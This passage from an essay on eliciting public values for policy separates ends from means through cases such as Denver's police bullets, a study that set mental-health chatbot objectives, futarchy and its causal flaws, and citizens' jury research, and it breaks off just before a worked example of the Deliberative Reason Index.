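Even a respondent who accepts a supposition may add to it. Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Devin Caughey (2018) describe the general problem in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. Researchers often vary one fact in a story and attribute any difference in people's answers to that fact. But if they tell half of their respondents that a foreign country is a democracy, those respondents may also imagine it as richer or more likely to be an ally. Any of these beliefs could explain why they are less willing than the other half to go to war with the country. *Information equivalence* holds when the two versions of a story affect only the belief that the researcher means to change.

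Suppose a man supports speed cameras only because he expects them to prevent crashes. He gives safer roads a weight of 1 and believes the cameras raise the chance of safer roads by 0.3, so his support is 0.3. An organiser asks whether he would want the cameras if they did not prevent any crashes, which ought to reduce his support to zero. He reasons that the cameras could fail only if drivers ignored them and paid the fines. The town would then have more money, which he gives a weight of 0.5, and he thinks the fines would raise the chance of this by 0.4. His support is now 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, so he says yes. The organiser concludes that he wants speed cameras for their own sake.

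The reason he supports them in the supposed world did not exist in the real one. More generally, when a supposition changes the expected chance of one objective by δⱼ, the change in support is

φⱼ × δⱼ + Σₖ φₖ × δₖ

where the second term adds up everything else the person takes the supposition to imply. The organiser wants to observe the first term alone. Asking more people will not remove the second, because many of them may make the same inference.

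The death-penalty question has the same defect. A respondent who hears that executions do not deter might conclude that courts carry out too few of them, and want more executions. Another might conclude that murderers cannot control themselves, and feel that they deserve punishment less. Both have changed other beliefs as well as their estimate of the murder rate.

The simplest remedy is to state the other facts. The organiser could say that the cameras prevent no crashes and make the town no money. This rules out the inferences she has thought of, but the man may then wonder why the town installed the cameras.

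Dafoe and colleagues propose explaining the changed fact by an event that could easily have gone the other way. In their scenario, something close to chance decides whether a country becomes a democracy, so respondents have less reason to imagine that the country would also differ in other ways. They found that this reduced the problem more than adding background details did, though it did not eliminate it. For the death penalty, an organiser might describe two similar neighbouring states (an invented case). A court in one abolished the penalty because of a drafting error in the law, and ten years later the two states still had the same murder rate. Respondents can't infer anything about the state's prisons or criminals from the drafting error, and the comparison gives them some reason to accept that the penalty made no difference.

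The organiser should also ask what people assumed. Questions about belief like those Royzman and colleagues used would show whether respondents accepted that the murder rates were equal, and further questions would show whether they imagined the two states differing in some other way. She would do better to report how many people rejected the supposition, and treat their wants as unknown, than to discard their answers. Those who accepted it may be more trusting, or may have doubted deterrence from the start, so she could not infer from their answers what the others want.

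She can also reverse the question, keeping the effect and removing the policy. Would the man be content if crashes became just as rare without any cameras? Would Anna accept reactors if early deaths fell by as much as she expects from the ban? People may find this easier to imagine, because they don't have to believe that something they trust has failed. Anna would accept the reactors, while Ben would still object. But the question would have to include how the crashes or deaths came to fall, and a participant might dislike that substitute for unrelated reasons.

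## Asking the public for ends and experts for means

Laddering and the counterfactual test both start from a person's position on a policy and work back to the ends behind it. An organiser can avoid that work by asking the public only what they want to achieve and how much each aim matters. She asks experts how well each policy option would achieve each aim, and combines their answers with the public's.

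### Denver's bullets

In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed handgun bullets with hollow-point ones, which flatten on impact. They said the old bullets often failed to stop an armed attacker. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups objected that hollow-point bullets caused much worse injuries. Each side turned to ballistics experts, and public hearings settled nothing. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, who described the dispute in *Science* in 1976, thought politicians and experts were doing each other's jobs. Politicians were arguing about ballistics, and experts who recommended particular bullets were in effect deciding how much injury the police should inflict.

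Hammond and Adelman asked one group what a bullet should do and another what real bullets would do. The arguments centered on three concerns: how badly a bullet injures the person it hits, how reliably it stops that person from shooting back, and how much it endangers bystanders. City council members and others with a stake in the decision judged imaginary bullets described only by their scores on these concerns, so they didn't have to guess what each bullet would do. A separate panel of experts rated real bullets on the same concerns without saying which they preferred.

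The researchers could then work out how heavily each person weighed each concern. If someone's approval drops sharply when the injury score rises but hardly changes with the danger to bystanders, she cares more about injury. Hammond had used this method since the 1950s (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018, *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*). In one early study, ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from inkblot tests. Hammond fitted a weighted sum of four clues from the test to each clinician's judgements of 39 patients, then used it to predict the same clinician's judgements of the other 39. The median correlation between prediction and judgement was 0.85. A simple weighted sum can therefore closely imitate a person's judgements, even if the person could not have stated the weights. This doesn't show that people think in weighted sums,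 and Hammond later said he had overemphasised the technique.

People in Denver weighted the concerns differently, and the final calculation gave all three equal weight. The table shows how such a calculation works, using invented ratings from 0 to 100, where higher is always better. In the last two columns, one concern gets 60% of the weight and the others get 20% each.

| | Limits injury | Stops attacker | Spares bystanders | Score, equal weights | Score, 60% on stopping | Score, 60% on injury |
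|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old round-nosed bullet | 60 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 32 | 48 |
| Police's hollow-point | 20 | 90 | 70 | 60 | 72 | 44 |
| Third bullet | 65 | 60 | 60 | 62 | 61 | 63 |

In Denver too, the calculation selected a bullet that neither side had argued for. The experts judged that it stopped people more reliably than the old bullet while injuring them less and putting bystanders at less risk. It also caused less injury than the bullet the police had asked for. The council and the other parties accepted it, and the police adopted it.

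Like the third bullet in the table, the new bullet beat the old one on every concern, so anyone who cared about any of those concerns had a reason to prefer it, however they weighted them. Weights mattered only in choosing between the new bullet and the police's hollow-point. Denver was lucky that such a bullet existed. The dispute may also have ended because somebody looked beyond the two bullets being argued over, which a good mediator might have done without separating facts from values. Hammond drew the stronger lesson. *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge* (Hammond, Harvey and Hastie, 1992) argues that failing to separate fact from value wastes knowledge and causes unnecessary disputes.

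### Objectives for a chatbot

Konya and colleagues tried a similar division of labour in *Chain of Alignment*, the 2024 paper that supplied the formula for support. They wanted to score a language model's replies to people asking about mental health, and they treated three kinds of request separately: general information, non-urgent problems, and crises in which someone might be in danger.

About 600 Americans took part, roughly half in each of two online sessions. In the first session, participants shared experiences, discussed what made these conversations difficult, and wrote more than 1,000 statements about the outcomes a chatbot should cause or avoid and the values it should respect. About ten people voted on each statement, and a model estimated the remaining votes, as in other Remesh sessions. GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, turned the statements with the broadest support into a draft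 list of objectives. Seven mental health experts reworded the draft in a workshop, and participants in the second session voted on the result.

Each final list contained five to seven good outcomes, such as "The user avoids impulsive actions", five to seven bad outcomes, such as the user developing harmful stereotypes about mental health, and five to seven values, such as compassion. Between 96% and 98% of participants supported each list as a whole. Support was at least 92% in every demographic group.

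The experts then wrote between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of request. One rule, for example, is that the model should never promise that a recommendation "will" improve a symptom. For each rule and objective, several experts said whether following the rule would help the objective, hurt it or make no difference. The rating for that pair is the share who said "help" minus the share who said "hurt". If five of seven experts said a rule would help and one said it would hurt, the rating would be 5/7 − 1/7, or about 0.57. A rule's overall rating is its average rating across all the objectives on the list.

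To score a reply, another language model marks how closely it follows each relevant rule, from −1 to 1. The score is the average of these marks, with higher-rated rules counting for more. On 65 test replies, the scores correlated at 0.841 with experts' direct judgements of how well the replies served the objectives. A reply that the experts judged favourably would score higher than one they judged unfavourably about 96% of the time.

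The method therefore reproduces expert opinion well, at least on a small sample. The test did not show whether it serves the public's objectives, because nobody followed real users to see if they avoided impulsive actions. The ratings also reflect how many experts expect a rule to help, but not how much. A rule that all seven experts think would help slightly gets a higher rating than one that four think would save lives and three think would do nothing. In the formula for support, by contrast, the size of the effect matters as much as its direction. The ratings hardly affected this test, though, since the correlation was still 0.833 when Konya and colleagues weighted every rule equally.

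They also asked the experts whether they personally supported each rule before asking how it would affect the objectives. Personal support was a slightly misleading guide to how informative each rule was about the quality of a reply, with an average correlation of −0.17. The ratings against the objectives did a little better, at 0.23. These are weak correlations from a small study, but they suggest that specialists too may give better answers when asked about a particular result than when asked what they favour.

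### Why nearly everyone agreed

Konya and colleagues contrast the support for their objectives with the 76% support for a mental health policy from an earlier version of the process. They suspect that support rose because participants no longer had to predict anything, so they could not disagree over forecasts.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the 2024 paper seems to compare a whole list of objectives with a single instruction, and different people voted on them at different times. The earlier project, reported in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023), produced guidelines for AI assistants on medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. Overall support for the medical guidelines was 75%. The 76% figure matches support for one clause in them, which says that the assistant should respond kindly to people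 in a mental health crisis and suggest a counsellor or helpline.

Support for individual clauses in the earlier project ranged from 63% to 95%. The clauses were instructions about behaviour and did not separate ends from means, yet at least one received almost as much support as the objectives. In the medical guidelines, 81% supported having the assistant say that it is not a doctor, but only 63% supported having it share scientific information while withholding diagnosis and treatment advice. The less popular clause takes away something users might want, so people have to decide whether the protection is worth the loss.

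The objectives don't require such choices. Hardly anyone wants a distressed person to act on impulse or a chatbot to lack compassion, so the high support could come from broad wording rather than from separating ends from forecasts. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by randomly assigning each participant one of four kinds of statement (the examples are invented).

| | Broad | Precise |
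|---|---|---|
| Objective | Users in crisis stay safe. | Fewer users die by suicide, even if the police visit more people who did not want them. |
| Rule | Respond responsibly to users in crisis. | Alert the emergency services whenever a user mentions suicide. |

If removing forecasts produces the agreement, people should agree more about precise objectives than about precise rules. If broad wording produces it, people should agree much more about broad objectives and rules than about precise ones. Both explanations could be partly right, and the experiment would show how much each contributes.

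Broad objectives also leave conflicts for somebody else to settle. The list for non-urgent problems includes the user feeling validated and reassured as a good outcome, and the user developing a clinically inaccurate view of mental health as a bad one. The public agreed almost unanimously on both. Suppose a woman is certain that she has a disorder and is wrong. The chatbot may not be able to both reassure her and correct her. Participants ranked the objectives, which might have settled the question, but the scoring method averages a rule's effects across all of them equally. The answer therefore depends on which rules the experts happened to write, and the public has no say in it.

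The sample may also have helped. Only 19% of participants were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 52% of Americans in a 2023 survey. Someone who thinks chatbots should not discuss mental health at all may support every objective on the list without expressing her main worry.

### Voting on values, betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson would replace the panel of experts with a betting market. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, Hanson (2007) describes a form of government he calls *futarchy*, in which elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and the government adopts a proposal whenever market prices clearly indicate that it would raise that measure. He doesn't want to give experts power directly, because they might use it for their own benefit. In the shorter *Futarchy*, he says that betting gives non-experts a reason to keep quiet,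 since people who overrate their knowledge eventually lose their money.

Suppose that welfare is measured on a scale from 0 to 1 and the proposal is a carbon tax. In one market, people trade a contract that will pay the eventual welfare figure in dollars, but all trades are cancelled and refunded if the government does not adopt the tax. A second market trades the same contract, with trades cancelled if the government does adopt it. A trader who expects welfare to reach 0.62 with the tax should pay up to 62 cents in the first market. If the price settles at 62 cents there and 60 cents in the second market, traders expect the tax to improve welfare, and it becomes law.

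The choice of measure is then crucial. One of Hanson's examples adds up the square roots of each social group's income, so that gains to poorer groups count for more. Raising one group's income from 1 to 4 adds 1 to the total, while raising another's from 100 to 103 adds only about 0.15. He would allow representatives to include lifespan, leisure, the environment and happiness. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* also lets them count actions that people consider good or bad in themselves, so a country's score could fall if it tortured suspects.

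Hanson's evidence for markets is that they forecast well. In American presidential elections, betting markets came closer to the result than major opinion polls in 451 of 596 comparisons. Markets also beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales in six of eight cases. He acknowledges that nobody had compared markets with academic experts. Elections and sales also produce a clear answer fairly soon, whereas the effects of a carbon tax on national welfare could take decades to appear.

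No country has adopted futarchy, but some cryptocurrency projects use a version of it. MetaDAO, which began in 2023, decides on proposals based on whether traders expect them to raise the price of a project's token. In 2025 Optimism, a blockchain network, ran a trial in which forecasters trading with play money helped choose which projects received grants. These experiments test only the betting half of the idea. Holders of the same token can agree fairly easily that they want its price to rise, but a country first has to agree on what counts as welfare.

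Even with such a simple aim, people can manipulate the vote. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes how a proposer can push up the price on the adoption side without creating matching value for token holders. It concludes that a robust system still needs people to review proposals.

### When a price does not measure an effect

A deeper objection is that these prices may not estimate the effects of a decision at all. In 1996, Iowa Electronic Markets prices implied that another Republican would have won a larger share of the vote than Bob Dole, the party's nominee for president. Hanson cites this as an example of useful advice. But suppose a little-known Republican could have won the nomination only by proving unexpectedly popular. Traders betting on his share of the vote *if nominated* would have assumed he had proved popular. The price could have been high even if the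 party would have done worse by simply choosing him.

Dynomight writes in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that if there is a 90% chance of A given B, someone who *observes* B should expect A, but cannot infer from this how likely A would be if someone *made* B happen. The 2015 post *Prediction Markets are Confounded* had already argued that this difference could lead a futarchy to make the wrong decision.

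Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, also devised an example with coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that this side is heads. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if a coin lands heads. The organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price and refunds everyone who bet on the other. A day before trading closes, he reveals which side coin B always lands on.

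Before that day, a contract on coin B should cost 59 cents if its price measures the chance of heads. But if coin B turns out to land tails, nobody will flip it, and its buyers will get their money back. They lose only in the rare case where the market errs and coin B is flipped anyway, so the contract is worth nearly a dollar. When Bolton Bailey ran the experiment, traders bid coin B far above coin A.

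Here the truth comes out in time for the market to choose correctly. In a second version it may not. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that trading ends at once, and a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser reveals the truth about coin B. Suppose coin B is the more expensive. If trading ends first, he flips it, and it has a 59% chance of landing heads. If he reveals the truth first, he flips it only if it lands heads. Since each event is equally likely to come first, the fair price of coin B is

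(½ × 0.59 + ½ × 0.59) ÷ (½ + ½ × 0.59) ≈ 0.74

The top line is the chance that he flips coin B and it lands heads, and the bottom line is the chance that he flips it. At 74 cents, coin B costs more than coin A, so if trading ends early, the market picks the worse coin.

Hanson agrees in his reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, that both prices are badly biased. He traces the bias to decisions made after traders have set a price and new information has then appeared. He would avoid it by announcing the time of a decision just beforehand and by letting people with the decision-makers' information trade. If nobody knows when the decision will come, a market could offer "wait" as a third option at every point when it might be made. Organisers could also make some decisions at random and base the prices on those alone.

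These remedies solve the problem with the coins, and the first two seem practical for a committee that meets on a fixed date. They are harder for a government to use, because it learns things constantly and doesn't share all of them. Random decisions would give cleaner estimates, but a minister would occasionally have to introduce a policy that traders expected to do harm. Expert panels find it about as hard to tell causes from correlations, so this is a reason to check the source of any forecast, whether it is a market price or an expert's opinion.

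### Choosing an end before seeing the means

Denver's bullets, the chatbot objectives and futarchy all depend on the same argument. People can say what they want before anyone proposes a way to get it, and which way works best is a factual question, so the public only needs to judge ends and can leave the choice of means to whoever predicts best. Hanson, writing in BBC Focus (2009), argues that citizens can keep control of national ends while relying on better information about what works.

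John Dewey rejected the idea that people can settle their ends before considering the means. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he discusses a comic essay by Charles Lamb about people who discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside. They like it so much that they burn down more houses to get it. Dewey thinks the story is absurd because these people value the pork without considering what they destroy to get it. Any means has results besides the end, and knowing about them can change how much someone wants the end.

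A list of ends drawn up before anyone discusses means will probably leave out some objectives that people would weight heavily. Supporters of the division can answer that "houses stay standing" is simply another such objective, but nobody listing aims for dinner would mention it until somebody proposed setting fire to a house. In the same way, the wish that police not torture suspects may occur to people only when they hear how the police intend to reduce burglary.

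An organiser can reduce the problem by taking the experts' plan back to the public. The 2023 process did this by asking people to comment on the guidelines after experts had revised them, then holding a final vote. The chatbot study did not take its rules back to participants for comment or a vote. A vote would have let participants' own forecasts of what the rules would do influence the result again. But the organiser could have told participants what experts expected each rule to do, then asked whether the rule had any effect, or involved any conduct, that the objectives failed to cover.

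The philosopher Henry Richardson adds that people often have to make an end more definite before they can pursue it, by deciding what it requires, when and for whom. He calls this specification in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), and in *Democratic Autonomy* (2002) he argues that government agencies do it all the time. If a legislature tells an agency to keep workplaces reasonably safe, officials have to decide how safe is reasonable, and they cannot settle that with evidence about accidents, however much they have.

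The mental health experts had to do the same. One rule they rated as serving the objective "The user avoids impulsive actions" tells the chatbot not to give unsolicited advice on personal decisions, such as "You should just break up with your partner." They may have predicted that such advice makes people act rashly. But they also had to decide which actions count as impulsive. For someone with a violent partner, leaving tonight might be the most sensible choice. Whether it counts as impulsive depends partly on what the objective means, which the public had not specified.

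### What a weight means

People can also misjudge how much they care about an aim if they don't know what is at stake. Suppose a Denver resident thinks a one-point rise in the chance of stopping an attacker matters exactly as much as a one-point fall in the chance of killing him. The available bullets have a 30% to 80% chance of stopping him and a 20% to 30% chance of killing him, so the ranges are 50 points and 10 points. If each concern is rated on a scale from the worst available bullet to the best, she should give stopping five times the weight of killing. If the police then rule out every bullet with a stopping chance below 70%, both ranges are 10 points, and she should weight the two concerns equally, even though her values have not changed.

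More generally, if each unit of improvement on concern *i* is worth *kᵢ* to someone, and the options differ by *Rᵢ* units, then the right weight on a worst-to-best scale is proportional to

*kᵢ* × *Rᵢ*

A person asked only "How important is stopping an attacker compared with limiting injury?" cannot know *Rᵢ*, so her answer has no clear meaning. Ralph Keeney regards asking about importance without giving ranges as the most common serious mistake in setting priorities. Decision analysts often use *swing weights* instead. They ask a person to imagine the option that is worst in every respect, choose which concern she would most like to improve from worst to best, and compare the other improvements with that one.

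Telling people the ranges may not be enough. Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber reported in 1993 that when they changed the ranges, people adjusted their importance judgements too little. An organiser therefore needs questions that make people think about the actual improvements, as swing weighting does.

The same problem affects how we read the Denver weights, because people judged imaginary bullets. If the imaginary ones varied much more in injury than the real ones, the weights would not suit the real choice. Hammond's own principle of *representative design*, as Dhami and Mumpower explain it, would guard against this by requiring a laboratory task's statistical properties to match those of the situation the researcher wants to learn about. Few researchers follow it when they study people's judgements, and Hammond admitted that he had not always done so.

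Hanson's approach partly avoids the difficulty by attaching weights to units. In one of his examples, a central bank would be judged by growth minus unemployment minus inflation, so one percentage point of each counts the same. These weights have a definite meaning whatever the options are. But representatives would need to think hard about whether a point of unemployment is as bad as a point of inflation, and whether it matters as much at 3% as at 15%.

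The public can therefore name its aims without knowing much about the options, but it usually cannot weight those aims well until experts describe what the options could achieve. The rankings of chatbot objectives have this weakness because participants ranked better understanding against other good outcomes without learning how much a chatbot could contribute to any of them.

### Expert judgements about error

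The claim that means are a factual question also needs qualifying, because experts have to decide when the evidence is good enough. Douglas argues in *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning* that experts are responsible for considering the consequences of error when they make empirical claims, and should not try to keep all ethical considerations out of their reasoning.

Suppose an expert has to say whether a rule would help suicidal users, and she thinks there is a probability *p* that it would. If she says yes and is wrong, the harm is *A*. If she says no and is wrong, the harm is *B*. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *A* from saying yes and *p* × *B* from saying no, so she should say yes only if

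*p* > *A* ÷ (*A* + *B*)

If wrongly approving the rule is four times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, an expert should say yes only when she is more than 80% sure. If the two errors are equally bad, 50% is enough. Two experts who agree completely about the evidence could therefore give different answers because their values differ. The chatbot study asked experts whether each rule would help, hurt or have no effect, so its ratings could hide such differences in values.

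The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide what to do with them. This would help a great deal here. An organiser could ask each expert how likely a rule is to help and by how much, and the public could say how cautious to be. Some value judgements would remain, because experts still have to choose how to arrive at a probability. For example, researchers cannot rate the stopping power of bullets by shooting people, so the American government commissioned a mathematical model of how handgun bullets incapacitate them, which *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition* describes. Someone had to decide what counted as incapacitated, and a police officer and a civil liberties lawyer might well choose differently.

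### Who writes the list

Separating ends from means gives considerable power to the people who run the process. Konya and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2023 paper. The facilitators decided how to inform participants, which questions to ask, which clauses to include in the first draft, which experts to consult and which of their suggestions to accept. They also found the experts through their personal networks. Konya and colleagues warn that biased or ignorant facilitators could damage the legitimacy of the process, and they recommend detailed guides, oversight and transparency.

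In the chatbot study, experts also reworded the public's objectives before the final vote. The vote gave the public some protection, since participants could have rejected wording they disliked. But if the experts had dropped an objective, participants in the second session could not have noticed, because they had not seen the first session's statements. The organisers could have published those statements alongside the draft and explained each omission.

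Leaving a concern out can settle a dispute before anyone argues about it. Denver's three concerns did not include whether the police should shoot less often, or whether minority residents would trust a force that carried more powerful ammunition. Someone who cared mostly about those questions could answer honestly about every hypothetical bullet and still have no influence on what worried her. In futarchy, representatives would have this power over the definition of welfare. Hanson suggests, for example, that they might give people in other countries a tenth of the weight of citizens, which could change many policies without anyone voting on them.

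The organiser may also end up overruling the people she consulted. Hylland and Zeckhauser proved that combining people's wants separately from their beliefs can lead a group to reject an option that every member prefers. If the public hates the resulting policy, she will have to explain that it follows from what they said they wanted, and they may reasonably ask who drew that conclusion.

### Christiano's defence

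The philosopher Thomas Christiano thinks democracy can survive citizens' dependence on experts. In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), he argues that citizens should choose society's aims, including how to trade them off, while politicians and officials work out how to achieve them. Most people have neither the time nor the training to compare ways of reducing unemployment, but they can think about how much unemployment matters compared with other things, and an economist has no special claim to be right about that. If officials faithfully pursue the chosen aims, citizens are still in charge, because the aims determine what the expertise is used for.

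This answers the complaint that keeping the public away from policy details is undemocratic. It also explains why weights matter so much. Almost everyone wants both lower unemployment and lower inflation, so a public that could only approve each aim would choose very little.

Christiano's defence is weaker if ends keep changing as people learn about means. He can accept some of this, since citizens can see what their aims led to and revise them at the next election. But an election gives people only a rough way to object to a particular result, and a consultation that ends once the public has approved its objectives gives them no way to object at all.

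He also has to explain how people who don't understand the means can tell whether officials are pursuing the right ends. In later work he relies partly on competition between experts, and on people such as politicians and journalists who know enough to question specialists and explain the answers to everyone else. Their scrutiny works only if the aims are definite enough that officials could fail to meet them. If the public asks for fewer suicides among users, a critic can compare each year's figures, whereas officials could claim that nearly any set of rules satisfies a request for compassion.

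## Whether deliberation reveals wants or changes them

People in a deliberative consultation may revise their aims over a weekend, rather than at the next election as in Christiano's account. If support for a policy falls between a survey at the start and another at the end, the organiser can't tell from the surveys whether participants learned something about the policy or came to want something different.

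### Ends that people bring and ends they work out when asked

In *Deliberation and Ideological Domination*, Przeworski (1998) defines deliberation as discussion intended to change the preferences on which people decide how to act. He argues that most political deliberation is about means. On this account, participants arrive with their ends already formed, and discussion changes what they expect policies to do. Their final positions are then a better guide to their ends than their first ones, provided that their new beliefs are more accurate than their old ones.

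Przeworski treats it as an open question whether a vote that follows deliberation is more likely to rest on true beliefs about what policies cause. He opens his chapter with Hillary Clinton's 1994 remark about opponents whose messages were politically effective "even though substantively wrong". Stokes, who adopts Przeworski's definition in the same volume, looks for situations in which deliberation has perverse results.

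A different account starts from doubts about whether people have settled wants at all. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff subtitled a 1991 paper on value elicitation "Is there anything in there?" One possible answer is that people already hold a value for whatever we might ask about, so we only have to find the right question. Another is that they hold a few basic values and work out the rest when asked. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic describes the view, which had emerged from two decades of research, that people often construct their preferences during the questioning.

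Slovic's evidence includes *preference reversals*, in which people give different answers to two questions that ought to have the same answer. Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of $10 and another a 10% chance of $90. Many people offered a choice like this take the safer bet, but ask a higher price for the long shot when selling both. Someone who preferred the safer bet should ask more for it. We can't tell from the two answers which bet they prefer, and perhaps they have no preference until a question prompts one.

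This is a serious problem for measuring weights, but less of one for identifying ends. The person wants more money in both tasks, but changing the question affects how they trade the chance of winning against the size of the prize. Similarly, a resident might know that he wants both a thriving forest and a decent road, but not how much forest he would give up for the road. Deliberation could not reveal that weight, because he would be deciding on it for the first time.

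Both accounts can therefore be true of the same person, and an organiser needs a way to tell how much of a change came from beliefs and how much from ends.

### Dividing up a change

In an invented example, a woman supports a new dam only because she wants local farms to survive droughts. Before a weekend of deliberation she gives this objective a weight of 0.8 and thinks the dam would raise its chance by 0.5, so her support is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40. Afterwards the weight is 0.6 and the believed effect 0.2, so her support is 0.12. It has fallen by 0.28, which we can divide as follows:

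- The change in belief, at her original weight: 0.8 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.24
- The change in weight, at her original belief: (0.6 − 0.8) × 0.5 = −0.10
- The interaction between them: (0.6 − 0.8) × (0.2 − 0.5) = +0.06

The interaction appears because the first two lines overlap. Each is calculated with the other number held at its original value, so together they subtract too much.

There is no single correct way to divide the 0.06 interaction. If her belief changed first, it accounts for −0.24 and her weight for the remaining −0.04. If her weight changed first, it accounts for −0.10 and her belief for −0.18. Splitting the interaction evenly gives −0.21 for belief and −0.07 for weight. Belief accounts for most of the change in all three cases, but its share ranges from 64% to 86%.

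To do this for real participants, an organiser has to measure each person's weights, beliefs and support for the policy before and after deliberation. She should do the calculation person by person. If one participant's weight falls from 0.8 to 0.2 while another's rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the average stays at 0.5 although both have changed. The weights must also refer to the same amount of improvement each time. Otherwise, a participant who learns that the dam could help only a few farms might seem to care less about farms.

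She would also want a comparison group that did not deliberate, which some deliberative polls include. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* compares people who attended a deliberative weekend with a control group, and includes a survey about a year later. Adding questions about weights to surveys like these would help distinguish a lasting change in what people want from a mood that passes when they get home.

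New objectives are harder to deal with. Suppose the woman learns during the weekend that the dam would flood a village, which the first survey did not mention, and gives saving the village a weight of 0.5. She might have cared about it earlier had anyone told her, or her concern might have developed as she listened to the villagers. The organiser could have asked about the village in the first survey, but the question itself might have made her start to care. One solution is to ask a random half of the participants about a long list of objectives beforehand, and everyone afterwards. If the two halves finish with similar weights, the early questions probably had little effect on those weights.

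Even with all this information, the division doesn't explain what caused the change. Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007), in *The Ends of Deliberation*, point out that beliefs and desires are not neatly distinct in real deliberation. People tend to believe what suits their values, and information can affect which of their values they apply. If the woman came to care less about farming, and this made her readier to believe that the dam would do little for farmers, part of the −0.24 came from a change in her ends.

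### The Bloomfield Track

Niemeyer and Dryzek studied a *citizens' jury*, a small panel of citizens who hear evidence and discuss an issue. The jury met in Queensland, Australia, in 2000 to consider the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through tropical rainforest that only four-wheel-drive vehicles could use. Supporters said the road gave isolated communities access to jobs and shops. Opponents said soil washing off it was destroying coral reefs. The twelve jurors spent four days on the question and ranked five options before and after. The table shows how many jurors ranked each option first.

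| Option | First choice before | First choice after |
|---|---|---|
| Surface the track with bitumen | 2 | 0 |
| Upgrade it with gravel | 1 | 0 |
| Stabilise the steep slopes | 4 | 2 |
| Leave it as it is | 3 | 3 |
| Close it and restore the land | 2 | 7 |

Seven jurors ranked closure last at the start, and none did at the end. One of the seven moved closure from last to first and bitumen from first to last.

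To find out why, the researchers had the jurors sort 42 statements about the track on a scale from −4 ("most disagree") to 4 ("most agree"), again before and after. Jurors could place only a fixed number of statements at each of the nine points, an approach known as *Q methodology*. These are the average positions of four of the statements.

| Statement, shortened | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
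| Erosion from the track is permanently damaging the reefs | 1.40 | −0.80 |
| The track is important for quick access to remote areas | 0.50 | −0.67 |
| There is little point in closing the track now that it exists | 0.58 | −1.58 |
| No development should be permitted in World Heritage areas | 0.92 | 1.92 |

Niemeyer and Dryzek conclude that the jurors' beliefs changed, while their basic commitments to the environment and to fair access for the community were "not substantially altered". The jurors took into account another route, further inland, that could also serve the communities. They came to see the track as useful mainly for tourism, and thought an upgrade might spoil the wilderness that tourists came for. They also stopped seeing the reef as an important concern, and worried instead that a road would open the rainforest to houses and businesses.

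The formula for support helps to show how these changes fit together. If the communities have another route, closing the track does them less harm, so a juror could accept closure while caring about their access as much as before. But losing the belief about the reef removed a reason for closing the track, so an organiser who had corrected only that belief would have expected support for closure to fall.

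The last statement in the table fits their conclusion less well. It is the closest of the four to a statement of values, and it rose by a full point. The averages are consistent with several explanations. Part of the rise may come from the fixed quotas, because when jurors moved the reef statement down, they had to move others up. Jurors might also have wanted a ban on development as a means of protecting the forest, and wanted it more once they expected a road to attract builders. Or some of them may have come to care more about the forest.

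Niemeyer (2004), in *Deliberation in the wilderness*, argues that the jury brought out an existing concern for the environment. Political interests had used symbolic arguments to divide people who shared this concern. Once the jury had dispelled those arguments, its members based their judgments largely on that concern. Niemeyer (2011), in *The Emancipatory Effect of Deliberation*, draws a similar conclusion from two cases, in which deliberation seemed to correct distortions caused by manipulation or by too much attention to emotive issues.

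The starting positions support this interpretation. Before the jury met, seven of the twelve members were closest to a viewpoint the researchers called Preservationist, which puts the environment first, yet only two ranked closing the road first. Niemeyer and Dryzek also compared every pair of jurors and found that the average correlation between their arrangements of the statements rose only from 0.45 to 0.52, while the correlation between their rankings of the options rose from 0.13 to 0.72. Jurors who had apparently agreed about the issues from the start came to agree about the road as well.

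However, these correlations compare jurors with each other, not with their earlier selves. If all twelve changed their minds in the same way, the correlations could stay the same. When jurors could respond to the statements without quotas, for example, all of them responded positively to the claim about reef damage before deliberation and negatively afterwards. Their ends could also have shifted together. So the small rise from 0.45 to 0.52 is compatible with a large shift in what everyone believed or wanted. Exit interviews help because they recorded how each juror thought their own beliefs and values had changed, but people who have just changed their minds may not remember well what they used to think.

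### Whether information or discussion moved the jurors

Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, found that the jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion that followed. They conclude that private reflection, which they call "deliberation within", may matter much more than theorists of deliberation usually suppose. If so, an organiser might get much of the benefit by giving many people good information and time to think, without gathering them in one room.

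The finding seems to favour Przeworski's account, since information is mostly about facts. But jurors also think about what matters to them as they take in facts, and a description of a forest can affect how much they care about it as well as what they believe. The information phase also came first, so the jurors may have had less left to change by the time they talked. To separate the effect of information from that of discussion, an organiser would need several juries, some of which held the discussion first.

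### The Deliberative Reason Index

*How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more general measure based on pairs like the jurors who shared a viewpoint but disagreed about the road. Its *Deliberative Reason Index* shows how closely agreement about reasons in a group matches agreement about what to do.

Participants respond to around 20 to 40 statements, which the researchers call *considerations*, and rank a small number of options. For every pair of participants, the researchers calculate the correlation between their responses to the statements, *c*, and the correlation between their rankings of the options, *p*. In a perfectly consistent pair the two numbers are equal. On a graph of *p* against *c*, the pair's distance from the line on which they are equal is

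|*c* − *p*| ÷ √2

Here are four invented pairs.

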